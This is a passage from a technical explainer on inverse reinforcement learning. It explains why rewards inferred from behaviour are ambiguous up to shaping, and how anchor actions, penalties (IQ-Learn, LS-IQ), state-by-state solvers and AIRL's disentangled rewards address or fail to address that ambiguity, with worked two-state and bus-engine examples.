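| All the optimal actions in every state | shaping, scaling, and anything else that keeps the same actions best |
| Total reward of each whole episode | shaping with zero potential at the starting states |
| Noisy choices between whole episodes | shaping with equal potential at all starting states |
| Noisy choices between clips of any length | none |
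| Error-free choices between clips of any length | scaling, and in some problems other changes that keep the order |

The softmax row applies whether the demonstrator acts randomly because it prefers entropy or because it makes mistakes. The choice between these explanations matters for estimating the reward, but the ambiguity is the same under both.

Noisy choices between clips are surprisingly informative about the reward, for the same reason that softmax behaviour is more informative than optimal behaviour. How often a person prefers one clip to another shows how far apart the two returns are, whereas the choices of someone who never errs show only which clip is better. Clips can also distinguish rewards that an exact critic cannot. For example, if a person compares clips of the can-collecting robot's successful searches with clips of its rescues, their choices reveal the −3 for a rescue,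 which a critic averages with the reward for successful searches.

I would not rely too heavily on that row of the table, because its result holds only if the noise follows the assumed formula exactly and people compare clips as short as a single step with no clip at all. If both clips in every pair have the same length, adding a constant to every reward adds the same amount to both returns, so we can't infer the constant from people's choices.

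### Exact critics are exempt

The ambiguity affects Q-functions inferred from behaviour, but not an exact critic from a known training run. In state B, a critic trained on the original reward has Q-values of 10 and 0, and one trained on the shaped reward has 5 and −5. The two agents behave identically, but their Q-values differ, and inverting either critic returns the reward it was trained on. It is easy to assume wrongly that exact critics share the ambiguity, because the same Bellman equation appears in both cases and shaping leaves the policy unchanged in both.

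The exemption no longer applies if the level of the Q-values is lost. Someone who has only the trained softmax policy can compute the soft advantage, Q − V, from its log-probabilities, but cannot compute V. Nor can V be recovered from a network that stores only advantages. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself, so no later processing of the policy can recover the level.

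If the training code itself added a shaping bonus, the recovered reward includes it, as it would any other bonus.

### What the ambiguity spares and what it spoils

Shaping doesn't affect many uses of a reward. Under the same dynamics and discount, it changes every policy's expected return from a starting state s₀ by −Φ(s₀), so the difference in expected return between any two policies stays the same. In the example, collecting beats leaving by 10 points from B under both rewards. We can therefore train a new agent on the recovered reward, or rank candidate policies, without knowing Φ.

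Rewards inferred from the same strictly optimal behaviour share the same best policies but may rank the other policies differently. Skalse and colleagues point out that this ranking matters too, because practical learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy.

Interpreting individual rewards is much less safe. Shaping can change a reward's sign, as it does for leaving in the example, and can reverse the order of two rewards in the same state. The reward for waiting is originally 1 higher than the reward for going, but 2.6 lower after shaping. However, if two actions in the same state have the same probabilities of leading to each next state, their shaping terms are equal, so the difference between their rewards is safe to interpret. Collecting and leaving both end the episode, so their rewards differ by 10 in both columns.

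For other pairs, Magnac and Thesmar identify a comparison that behaviour does determine. One plan is to take some action now and the reference action next period, and the other is to take the reference action in both periods. Both are followed by optimal actions. The difference in expected value between the plans does not depend on Φ, because the potential at the next state cancels out of each plan.

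A change in the dynamics causes a worse problem. Suppose the road to B deteriorates, so that going succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8. With the original rewards, going is now worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, so the agent should wait for its 1 point. With the shaped rewards from the table, going seems to be worth 3.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 4.05, so a retrained agent would set out for B. This is wrong because the 3.6 is an average over the old dynamics and stays the same when the road changes. If we had stored the shaping as a bonus of 4.5 for arriving in B, its average would have dropped to 0.45 along with the chance of arriving, and going would have had the correct value of 0.9. Both versions produce the same behaviour on the old road, so that behaviour can't show which one to use.

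Rewards that depend on the next state can mislead even someone with an exact critic. Suppose that going gives a reward of 1 on arrival in B and −4 if the trip ends early. On the old road this averages to 0, so the Q-function is the same as before. On the new road it averages to −3.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that we can choose such rewards to give any action whose dynamics have changed any average reward we like. Cao and colleagues' analysis does not include this problem, because it assumes that the reward depends only on state and action, as Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

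Seeing the demonstrator in both environments helps a good deal. A softmax agent at temperature 1 goes to B about 99.8% of the time on the old road and 47.5% on the new one, so the log-odds of going over waiting are 6.2 and −0.1. If the reward depends only on state and action, then

r(A,go) − r(A,wait) + 0.72V(B) = 6.2

r(A,go) − r(A,wait) + 0.09V(B) = −0.1.

Subtracting gives 0.63V(B) = 6.3, so V(B) = 10, which gives the original rewards for collecting and leaving. In A, the reward for going must be 1 less than the reward for waiting, but the level of the two rewards remains undetermined because the agent never returns to A. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two discounts, usually determine the reward up to a constant. They also warn that if the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward.

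### Fixing the level with an anchor action

Most records come from a single environment. In that case, machine-learning methods often choose among the possible rewards by penalizing large ones or by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. The classical remedy in economics is to assume that we know the reward of an anchor action in every state. Magnac and Thesmar's reference action is such an anchor, and Kang gives a three-step proof for the softmax model at temperature 1. We call the anchor a₀, and it may be a different action in different states.

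The log-probabilities first give the differences between Q-values:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s).

Next comes the level. The softmax rule gives V(s) = Q(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s). Using the Bellman equation for the anchor turns this into

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)|s,a₀].

V is the only unknown on the right-hand side. The equation has the form of the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) at each step, so it has exactly one bounded solution.

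With V in hand, the last step is arithmetic. Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every action, and subtracting γE[V(s′)] gives the reward.

In the two-state example, take waiting as the anchor in A, with a known reward of 1, and leaving as the anchor in B, with a known reward of 0. Leaving has a log-probability of −10, so V(B) = 0 + 10 = 10. Waiting has a log-probability of −6.2, so V(A) = 1 + 6.2 = 7.2. The Q-value of going is then about 7.2, and its reward is 7.2 − 0.72 × 10 = 0, as it should be. (An action that the demonstrator takes once in 22,000 visits is a poor anchor in practice, since few records would contain it even once.)

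Magnac and Thesmar show that knowing an action ends the process does not help identify the rewards, and neither does knowing only the payoffs at the final date. We need to know the reference payoff in every period. In the example, we know that both actions in B end the episode, but we still can't tell rewards of 10 and 0 from rewards of 5 and −5.

### Harold Zurcher's engines

Rust's bus engines suit this method well. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, so replacing an engine returns it to zero whatever it was before. If replacement costs the same amount R at every mileage x, the equation for the level becomes

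V(x) = −R − log π(replace|x) + γV(0).

The last term is the same for every engine, so the loss of value from wear depends only on how much more likely replacement becomes. Suppose Zurcher replaced a nearly new engine in one month out of 1,000 and a worn one in one month out of 20. The worn engine would be worth log(0.05/0.001) ≈ 3.9 less than the new one, measured in units of the spread of the private shocks rather than in dollars. Comparing the value this month with the discounted value at next month's mileage gives the cost of running the engine for a month.

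Rust reasons informally in the same way before setting out his model. Engines in the newer buses cost about 25% more to replace than those in the company's 1975 buses, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles and 14.6 months earlier on average. Rust infers that the newer buses' running costs must rise faster with mileage.

Kang describes the replacement cost as part of the model's specification rather than something to estimate. Choices determine only the difference between the cost of keeping an engine and the cost of replacing it, so raising both by the same amount at every mileage leaves the choices unchanged. An analyst can set the level of these costs by assuming a shape for the running costs. In a simulated version of the problem, econirl's *Bus engine replacement* (2026), running costs are proportional to mileage and therefore start at zero, and the replacement cost is instead one of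 two numbers to recover. Rust also had Zurcher's figures, which put the average cost of a replacement at $8,062, and used them to identify further parameters of the cost function. A price in dollars can convert costs from shock units into money.

An anchor fixes the level of a reward but does not separate the reward into its components. In Rust's model, for example, running costs include ordinary maintenance plus the probability of a breakdown times its cost, which includes lost goodwill. Rust had no records of breakdowns or maintenance spending, so he could estimate only the total.

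Rust also tested whether Zurcher was myopic. A myopic decision maker with suitable rewards could produce any pattern of choices, so the test could reject myopia only because Rust restricted the shape of the cost function. The replication *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?* resolved discrepancies in the data processing and found modest differences in the estimates but essentially the same p-values.

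### When the anchor's reward is wrong

Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because it does not limit which behaviour the model can describe. For the same reason, we cannot detect a false anchor from behaviour. The n assumed rewards supply exactly the n missing numbers, and every choice of them fits the data equally well. Once we interpret individual rewards or change the dynamics, however, the anchor becomes a claim about the world that may be false.

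Suppose the true rewards in the two-state example are the shaped ones, so that leaving B has a reward of −5. An analyst who assumes that this reward is 0 recovers rewards of 10 for collecting and 0 for going, when the true rewards are 5 and 3.6. The rewards recovered for A are wrong as well as those for B, because the inversion carries the error in B back to A.

In general, let e(s) be the assumed reward of the anchor minus its true reward. Subtracting the true equation for V from the mistaken one gives the error D in the value:

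D(s) = e(s) + γE[D(s′)|s,a₀].

The recovered reward for any action a is then wrong by

D(s) − γE[D(s′)|s,a],

which is a shaping term with potential −D. If e is the same in every state and the task never ends, D = e/(1 − γ) and every reward is wrong by exactly e. The anchor's reward can therefore be unknown, as long as it is constant, if all we want is to predict choices or compare policies, even under new dynamics.

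A constant error still matters to anyone who wants to interpret the recovered rewards. According to Zurcher's figures, a replacement cost $9,499 on the newer buses and $7,513 on the 1975 buses. Suppose an analyst could convert shock units into dollars, used the overall average of $8,062 for both groups, and assumed nothing about the running costs. Because the choices fix the gap between keeping and replacing, the recovered running costs would be $1,437 a month too low for the newer buses and $549 a month too high for the 1975 buses, but the predicted replacements would be the same.

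An anchor whose reward varies with the state distorts the recovered reward more. Suppose each mile on an engine adds one cent to the cost of rebuilding it, and the analyst assumes a constant cost that is right only for a new engine. Then D(x) is 0.01x dollars, because replacement resets the mileage, and so the error, to zero. If a bus runs 3,000 miles a month and γ = 0.99, the analyst overstates the monthly cost of keeping a new engine by 0.99 × $30, or about $30. At 200,000 miles the overstatement is about $10. The analyst mistakes the amount that another month of use adds to the eventual replacement cost for a running cost, and also underestimates how quickly running costs rise with wear.

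As long as the fleet and timetable stay the same, this mistaken reward still predicts Zurcher's decisions perfectly. If the company doubled each bus's monthly mileage, another month's use would add $60 to the cost of the next rebuild, but the recovered reward would still include a charge based on $30. Keeping an engine would then look about $30 a month too cheap at every mileage, so the analyst would predict too few replacements. If the analyst also knew the reward for a second action in the same states, they could check for the mistake before the mileage changed. The two sets of rewards would fix more values than the data leave undetermined, so they could turn out to be inconsistent with the observed choices.

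## Inverse soft-Q learning

Engineers who record a person steering a robot rarely know any of the rewards, so they usually have no anchor action to fix the level of the Q-values. IQ-Learn, Garg and colleagues' method, instead penalizes large rewards, without using a separate reward network.

### From a reward and a policy to one Q-function

The derivation starts from an older formulation of IRL, which searches for a reward and a policy together. Let ρ(s,a) be the learner's visit frequency, meaning how often it takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts γᵗ and the frequencies sum to 1. Let ρ_E(s,a) be the same quantity for the expert who gave the demonstrations. The problem is

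max over r, min over π of E_expert[r] − E_learner[r] − H(π) − ψ(r),

where the averages use these frequencies, H(π) is the learner's average entropy and ψ is a penalty on the reward. The temperature is 1 throughout. For any given reward, the inner minimization trains a learner to collect as much reward plus entropy as possible. The outer maximization looks for a reward under which the expert compares well even with that learner. Solving this directly means retraining the learner after every change to the reward, much as Rust had to solve the Bellman equation again for every guess.

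For a fixed policy, each reward has exactly one Q-function, so we can replace r by Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] and search over Q instead. Here V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the learner's actions.

This substitution simplifies the learner's terms. V(s) is the average of Q in state s plus the entropy there, so E_learner[r] + H(π) equals the average of V(s) − γV(s′) along the learner's path. Neighbouring terms cancel, as they do for shaping bonuses, and leave (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], where s₀ is the starting state.

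The penalty that Garg and colleagues use in most of their experiments is the average of r²/(4α) over the expert's visits. (The letter α stands for the temperature elsewhere, but here a larger α means a weaker penalty.) Writing φ(r) = r − r²/(4α) combines the expert's reward with its penalty, and the objective becomes

E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)].

The policy now appears only inside V. For a fixed Q, the softmax policy maximizes V in every state at once. If φ is increasing, raising V lowers both terms of the objective, so the softmax policy also solves the inner minimization, and no training is needed to find it. Substituting its value, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), leaves an objective J(Q) whose only unknown is Q.

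J is also concave, so any local maximum is a global maximum. J is concave because φ is concave and the log of a sum of exponentials, which is convex, enters with a minus sign. This argument again requires φ to be increasing, which holds for rewards below 2α, and Garg and colleagues prove that the optimum lies in that range. The guarantee applies to a table of Q-values. Training a neural network can still stop short of the global maximum because the network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

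### Training the Q-function

With a small set of actions, the algorithm is a modified form of soft Q-learning. It draws a batch of expert transitions, computes V from the Q-values with the log-sum-exp formula, and adjusts the network to increase J. With continuous actions, it adds an actor and alternates between improving Q for the current actor and using the soft actor-critic update to move the actor towards the softmax of Q. Garg and colleagues needed to add fewer than 15 lines of code to standard implementations.

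Estimating V(s₀) from starting states alone made the network overfit those states. The cancellation that produced this term works for any policy's visits, however, so the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over recorded transitions can take its place. When the learner can interact with the environment, half of these transitions come from its own experience and half from the expert. When it cannot, all of them come from the expert, and the objective simplifies to

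E_expert[log π(a|s)] − E_expert[(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)])²]/(4α),

because Q(s,a) − V(s) is the log-probability of the action. The first term is behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to predict the expert's actions and ignoring what happens next. In this offline version, the dynamics and the discount therefore enter only through the penalty.

A log usually contains one next state for each action, so code typically squares Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for single transitions rather than squaring its average over next states. According to a formula Kang derives for temporal-difference errors, this adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the squared average, in expectation. When the dynamics are random, training therefore also penalizes actions whose possible next states differ widely in value.

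Interaction with the environment can greatly improve imitation. Garg and colleagues built a three-state task lasting 100 steps, in which an unlucky move leads to a state the single demonstration never visits. Behavioural cloning learned the wrong action there and scored about 54 points on average, while the interactive version of IQ-Learn scored the full 100.

After training, the inverse Bellman operator gives a reward for each transition, Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

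### What the penalty decides

We can find the optimal reward by holding the learner's visits fixed. Each state-action pair then contributes ρ_E φ(r) − ρr to the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives φ′(r) = ρ/ρ_E, and since φ′(r) = 1 − r/(2α),

r(s,a) = 2α(1 − ρ(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a)).

The reward is therefore positive where the expert goes more often than the learner, negative where the expert goes less often, and zero where they match. It never exceeds 2α. In a task that never ends, it averages zero over the expert's visits, because the expert's and the learner's visit frequencies each sum to 1. The method would recover the same reward from an expert whose true reward was 5 at every step as from one whose true reward was −5 at every step.

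Some mismatch between the learner and the expert has to remain unless the expert maximizes only entropy. Perfect imitation would make every reward in the formula zero, and a learner with zero reward everywhere would maximize only entropy. For example, in a single choice between actions worth 2 and 1, an expert might pick the better one 73% of the time. With α = 0.5, the learner picks it 63% of the time and the recovered rewards are 0.14 and −0.38, a gap of about half the true one. With α = 10, which weakens the penalty, the learner picks it 72% of the time and the rewards are 0.26 and −0.69. The gap is now more accurate, but the penalty still determines the overall level of the rewards.

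As α grows further, the learner's behaviour approaches the expert's, and the penalty only determines which of the rewards that explain this behaviour is selected. It selects the one with the smallest average square over the expert's visits. In the two-state example, with the value at the end of an episode fixed at 0, that reward is almost identical to the one that comes from setting v = 0 everywhere, which penalizes waiting and leaving and gives almost nothing for going and collecting. The average square is small because the expert almost always goes and collects.

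Kang gives a general argument that, without the penalty, J assigns the same score to every shaped version of a reward. Subtracting any function Φ(s) from Q(s,a) lowers the average reward over the expert's visits by (1 − γ)E[Φ(s₀)]. The term that J subtracts for the learner's value at the start falls by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. Only the penalty distinguishes these rewards, and Kang calls this a preference rather than identification of the true reward. I think that is right, and more demonstrations would not help, because they would improve the estimates of the action probabilities without determining the level of Q in each state.

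The argument also applies to *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2024), which extends IQ-Learn to teams of agents. The paper gives the objective for a single Q-function without any penalty and describes its solution as unique. That objective does not fix the level, so the rewards computed from it would depend on incidental factors such as the network's initial weights.

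Changing the penalty changes the reward. Garg and colleagues list several alternative penalties, each corresponding to a different statistical distance between the learner's and the expert's visits to state-action pairs. The last three columns give the reward when the learner visits a pair half as often as the expert, equally often, and twice as often.

| Distance | Reward | Half | Equal | Twice |
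|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ², with α = 1 | 2(1 − ρ/ρ_E) | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log ½(1 + ρ_E/ρ) | 0.41 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Forward KL | ρ_E/ρ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reverse KL | −1 − log(ρ/ρ_E) | −0.31 | −1 | −1.69 |

In a simulated moon-landing task with one demonstration, agents trained with the first two performed about equally well, so we can't use good performance to decide which of these rewards to believe.

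The recovered reward can be said to explain the expert's behaviour only if the expert follows the softmax rule, and even then it may not be the expert's own reward. If a demonstrator chooses in some other way, a method of this kind still returns a well-defined reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this reward need not be the demonstrator's own.

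### Rewards where the expert never goes

The χ² formula has no finite value where ρ_E is zero, and in a continuous task the demonstrations miss almost every state-action pair. Garg and colleagues found training more stable when they also applied the penalty to the learner's own transitions. *LS-IQ* works out what this does. With half the penalty on each set of visits, the same calculation gives

r(s,a) = 4α(ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ),

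which always lies between −4α and 4α.

After this change, the learner's choices determine where part of the penalty applies, so the softmax of Q no longer solves the inner minimization exactly. *LS-IQ* corrects this with an additional critic that estimates the future penalty.

The paper also finds that IQ-Learn suffers from reward bias in tasks that can end early. If the value after the end is fixed at 0, mostly positive rewards encourage the learner to prolong the episode, and mostly negative ones encourage it to finish quickly, whatever the expert was trying to do. The forward KL reward in the table, for instance, is positive everywhere. A modified inverse Bellman operator remedies this by using the value r/(1 − γ) for final states instead of 0.

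*LS-IQ* also clips the training targets, and it fixes the reward targets for the learner's transitions and the Q-value targets for the expert's. Its agents outperformed strong alternatives, especially when the demonstrations contained states but no actions. Fixed targets have a drawback for recovering the reward, because the programmer has then chosen some of the values that the inversion returns. The paper leaves the size of the bias from the fixed Q-value target to future work.

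### How well the rewards matched

Garg and colleagues compared their recovered rewards with the true ones in five simulated tasks, using the Pearson correlation, which ignores differences in scale and offset.

| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.99 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | 0.92 |
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot) | 0.86 |
| Pong | 0.67 |

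The Hopper correlation comes from ten demonstrations and compares each episode's total recovered reward with its total true reward. Totals hide most of the effect of shaping, so this correlation is no evidence that the individual rewards are right. The table does not show whether the correlations for the other tasks are over episodes or single steps. The 0.99 for CartPole presumably compares totals too, because every step gives the same reward until the pole falls, which leaves no variation between single steps to correlate with. A method that gave every step the same positive reward would get a perfect correlation on that test.

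The comparison with other methods on Hopper is more informative. GAIL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the learner from the expert and rewards the learner for being classified as the expert, reached 0.90. SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 for every expert transition and 0 for every learner transition, reached 0.72. So IQ-Learn's totals ranked and spaced the episodes better than those of two methods designed mainly for imitation. The Hopper expert was a soft actor-critic agent, which suits a method that assumes softmax behaviour.

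Good imitation did not guarantee a well-matched reward. In Pong, the learner's average score was 19, close to the expert's 21, but its reward had the lowest correlation of the five. On a small grid, Garg and colleagues found that IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of Ziebart's maximum-entropy method in less than a third of the time. This agreement is a useful check on the algorithm, but the older method is subject to the same ambiguity among shaped rewards, so both could recover similar rewards that differ from the true one.

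Garg and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they cannot be reused directly in a different environment. In the density-ratio formula, both visit frequencies depend on where actions lead, so changing the dynamics changes the comparison that determines the reward.

### Preferences instead of demonstrations

Hejna and Sadigh's Inverse Preference Learning uses the same operator and a similar penalty to fit a critic to people's choices between clips. The predicted probability of choosing a clip is proportional to the exponential of its total implied reward, and the penalty added to the training loss is λ times the average squared implied reward.

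Preferences reveal more about the reward than demonstrations do, so the penalty has less ambiguity to resolve here. But adding a constant to every reward still leaves choices between clips of equal length unchanged. Hejna and Sadigh explain that this causes trouble in training because many reinforcement learning methods raise their Q-values step by step until they reach the optimum. If the implied reward drifts upwards at the same time, the optimum keeps rising too. Removing the penalty cut the average score from 73.6 to 10.4 on one Hopper dataset and from 57.6 to 13.8 on a task of moving a can.

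With the penalty, the method matched or outperformed the researchers' own version of the usual two-stage approach on six of eight benchmark datasets, and its results varied less between runs. The benchmark scores measure how well the trained policies perform, so they support the claim that training a policy doesn't require a separate reward network, but they are only indirect evidence about the implied rewards.

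### Solving for the reward state by state

In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020) also avoid adversarial training between reward and policy, but use a different method. They assume that the expert chooses actions by a softmax over hard Q-values, so the log-probabilities of actions in a state again give the differences between their Q-values. If the values of the next states are already known, subtracting them leaves equations for the rewards. The algorithm starts at the ends of episodes, where there is no next state, and works backwards, solving one small linear system per state. If the task has no clear end, it repeats the calculation until the estimates converge. Sampling and neural-network versions recover rewards without a model of the dynamics.

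Even if the data follow the assumed softmax rule exactly, this may not recover the true reward, although Kalweit and colleagues write that it does. As their appendix shows, the system for each state has rank n − 1 when there are n actions, so adding a constant to all the rewards in that state gives another solution. They suggest a solver such as least squares, whose standard version returns the smallest solution, in which the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the two-state example, it would give 5 for collecting and −5 for leaving in one state, and 1.3 for going and −1.3 for waiting in the other.

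Kalweit and colleagues ran their main test on Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects where 30% of moves go in a random direction. They measured how much true value a policy loses when it follows the learned reward instead of the true one. With 1.7 million transitions, the loss was 0.09 for the exact method, 1.47 for the sampling version, and 11.58 for maximum-entropy IRL. The exact method took under two minutes and maximum-entropy IRL about eight hours. The speedup is impressive, but the data followed the hard softmax rule that Kalweit and colleagues assume and maximum-entropy IRL does not. Shaping does not change the loss in true value, so the test could not have detected the missing constants.

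In a simulated driving task, an agent trained on the learned reward did much better than one trained on the true reward for the same number of iterations. Kalweit and colleagues attribute this to long-term information that the learned reward contains by design. This is useful for training, but it means the learned reward for one step partly describes later steps, as a shaping bonus does.

### Learning Q first and its level afterwards

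Chen and colleagues' loop-free method separates the parts of the problem that IQ-Learn solves together. It starts with a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. The network learns which direction to move an action to make it more typical of the expert. If the expert is softmax and the reference policy is uniform, this direction is the gradient of Q with respect to the action, divided by the temperature. Chen and colleagues train a Q-network to match these gradients and a second network to estimate the Q-network's soft value.

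Slopes determine Q only up to an offset b(s) in each state. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) recovers Q only up to this offset, and proves that the result ranks actions within a state exactly but cannot be used to compare states. The paper calls this quantity the "recovered reward", but it is a Q-value with an unknown offset. In the two-state example, it would rate going far above waiting, although going earns no reward.

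Chen and colleagues then train a third network for the offset. They require Q to be 0 at absorbing states, where episodes end, and penalize the squared implied reward everywhere else. Finally, they train a reward network to predict the clipped and normalized value of Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

Knowing that an action leads to an absorbing state does not determine the rewards before it, as Magnac and Thesmar showed, so the penalty determines the remaining offsets, as it does in IQ-Learn. These offsets also depend on the data. Chen and colleagues average over both expert data and data from a simple reference policy, such as one that acts at random. The table compares the zero-sum solution to the two-state example with the solutions a squared penalty would give using only expert data or only data from an agent that chooses actions by coin toss.

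| State and action | Original | Penalty, expert data | Penalty, coin-toss data | Zero sum in each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 1 | −6.2 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| A, go | 0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| B, collect | 10 | 0.01 | 6.0 | 5 |
| B, leave | 0 | −10 | −4.0 | −5 |

All four columns produce the same behaviour, up to rounding. But none of the inferred columns has the right value for collecting, and all of them make waiting look worse than going.

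Removing the offset network worsened results on all the tasks Chen and colleagues tried. In theory, changing the offset leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the offset is 0 at the end of an episode. The requirement at absorbing states may therefore matter mainly because it prevents a leftover bonus or penalty for ending the episode. Smaller and smoother rewards may also be easier to learn from.

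Chen and colleagues also compared recovered and true rewards sample by sample on the same state-action pairs, which is a stricter test than comparing episode totals. Over six tasks (three mazes, a simulated kitchen, pushing a block and turning a pen), their method had an average Pearson correlation of 0.77 and an average rank correlation of 0.85. IQ-Learn had 0.53 and 0.64, the second lowest of the nine methods on both measures, and its Pearson correlation in the kitchen was only 0.34. AIRL, an adversarial method, had 0.66 and 0.74. Garg and colleagues used none of these six tasks, so IQ-Learn's drop from 0.99 could come from harder tasks as well as from the stricter test. The demonstrations cannot determine the level of the rewards, so the 0.77 also partly reflects how well a preference for small rewards suits these tasks.

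## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and disentangled rewards

IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the dynamics under which the expert acted, so they may mislead an agent once those dynamics change. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is meant to remove this dependence. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) train a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's. One part of the classifier can represent the reward and another the value, and they transfer only the reward to a new environment.

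### Why a shaped reward fails when the road closes

In the two-state example, shaped rewards misled the agent when the road to B deteriorated. They also mislead it if the road closes, so that going always ends the episode. Going is then worth 0 with the original rewards and 3.6 with the shaped ones, while waiting is worth 1 with both. A softmax agent at temperature 1 would therefore go 27% of the time with the original rewards and 93% with the shaped ones.

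In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent travels back and forth between a hub and two side states, earning 1 for each return from one and losing 1 for each return from the other. Shaping can move these rewards to the outward trips without changing the best policy. If someone then swaps the destinations of the two outward actions, an agent trained on the shaped reward keeps choosing the action that used to lead to the good side state, and loses 1 on every round trip indefinitely.

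"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" calls a reward disentangled if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. It also states a theorem that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend only on the state. The theorem requires the true reward to be state-only, as the paper's appendix assumes, because any reward is disentangled with respect to itself. Even with that assumption, the theorem is slightly too strong, because the disentangled reward can also depend on the next state. A shaping bonus defined on individual transitions leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. The reward cannot favour particular actions, however, because an agent with a state-only reward is indifferent between actions when they don't affect the next state.

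### A classifier with the policy built in

GAIL, which rewards a learner for passing as the expert, leaves no usable reward behind. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best classifier gives every transition a probability of one half, whatever the task. AIRL avoids this by putting the learner's own action probabilities into the classifier, which estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

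D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)).

Here π is the learner's current policy, which we know, and f is a learned function.

If the learner visits every state as often as the expert does, and only their choices of action differ, a perfect classifier returns π_E/(π_E + π), where π_E is the expert's probability of the action. This matches the formula when exp f = π_E, so f is the log-probability of the action under the expert's policy. For a softmax expert at temperature 1, that is the soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). At the end of training, D is one half everywhere, but f still equals the soft advantage.

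The learner's reward is the log-odds of the classifier:

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π over the learner's actions is the learner's entropy, so the learner maximizes f plus an entropy bonus. Suppose the expert picks one action 73% of the time and the other 27%, while the learner picks each half the time. The log-odds are then 0.38 for the first action and −0.62 for the second, which moves the learner towards the first. When the learner picks the first action 73% of the time, both log-odds are zero, and f is −0.31 for the first action and −1.31 for the second.

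Training alternates between using logistic regression to teach the classifier to distinguish the learner's transitions from the expert's and updating the policy with any reinforcement learning method. An earlier design, GAN-GCL, classified whole trajectories, whose log-odds are the sum of f − log π over all steps plus a constant. Fu and colleagues found that this sum varied too much for good learning, so they kept only the term for a single step. Kang points out that this is not the exact classifier for single transitions, which would have to account for all the times and histories that can lead to them. The justification for the one-step version is that it gives the right kind of update for f and the right objective for the policy.

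Kang also observes that the resulting f contains nothing new. With enough data, behavioural cloning estimates the same log-probabilities, as Hotz and Miller did for economic choices. Any progress on recovering the reward must therefore come from how AIRL divides f into parts.

### Dividing the advantage into reward and value

The soft advantage equals r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), which is the true reward shaped with V as the potential. It is therefore a valid reward in the original environment but a poor one elsewhere. In the two-state example, setting v = 0 everywhere produced this reward. An agent that received it after the road closed would still go 99.8% of the time, because it rewards copying the expert's choices even where the reasons for them no longer apply.

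Fu and colleagues therefore give f a particular form:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is meant to learn the reward, and h the soft value. Rearranging gives g(s) = [f + h(s)] − γh(s′), which is the inverse Bellman operator for a single transition, with f + h in place of Q and h in place of V. After training, the analyst keeps g and discards h and the policy.

In practice, the reward at the end of training may suit only the learner's latest policy. Once the learner has stopped making some early mistake, the classifier is no longer trained on examples of it and can stop penalizing it. A new agent that starts from scratch will make that mistake again. To reduce the problem, Fu and colleagues train the classifier on the learner's transitions from the current round and the previous 20.

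### When g equals the true reward

The guarantee for AIRL, which Kang restates with each premise made explicit, says that g equals the true reward up to a constant if:

- the true reward depends only on the state;
- g and h depend only on the state;
- the dynamics are deterministic;
- every state is linked to every other;
- training reaches the exact optimum, where f equals the soft advantage on every possible transition.

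Two states are linked if some state can reach both of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Fu and colleagues call the requirement that every pair of states be linked the decomposability condition.

The proof compares two expressions for f. At the exact optimum,

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Let δ = g − r be the error in the reward and Δ = h − V the error in the value. Then

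δ(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

for every possible move. The left side does not depend on the action, so if s can lead to two different states, Δ must be the same in both. Links extend this equality to all states, so Δ is some constant c and δ = (1 − γ)c everywhere. A constant error in the reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends.

The result depends on each premise. If g may depend on the action, for example, the shaping ambiguity returns and any function h fits, because setting g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s) gives f = log π_E(a|s) for every h.

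The linking premise can fail in ordinary environments. For example, suppose an agent on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step. Each move changes the colour of its square, so no chain of links connects white squares to black ones. With γ = 0.9, raising the reward by 1 on every white square and lowering it by 0.9 on every black square leaves behaviour unchanged, because the agent alternates between colours whatever it does. If a later version of the game lets the agent stand still, the changed reward favours standing on white. A single square where the agent can stay is enough to link the colours, such as an edge square where bumping into the wall leaves it in place.

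A state that the agent can never re-enter, such as state A in the two-state example, causes a similar problem because nothing constrains h there.

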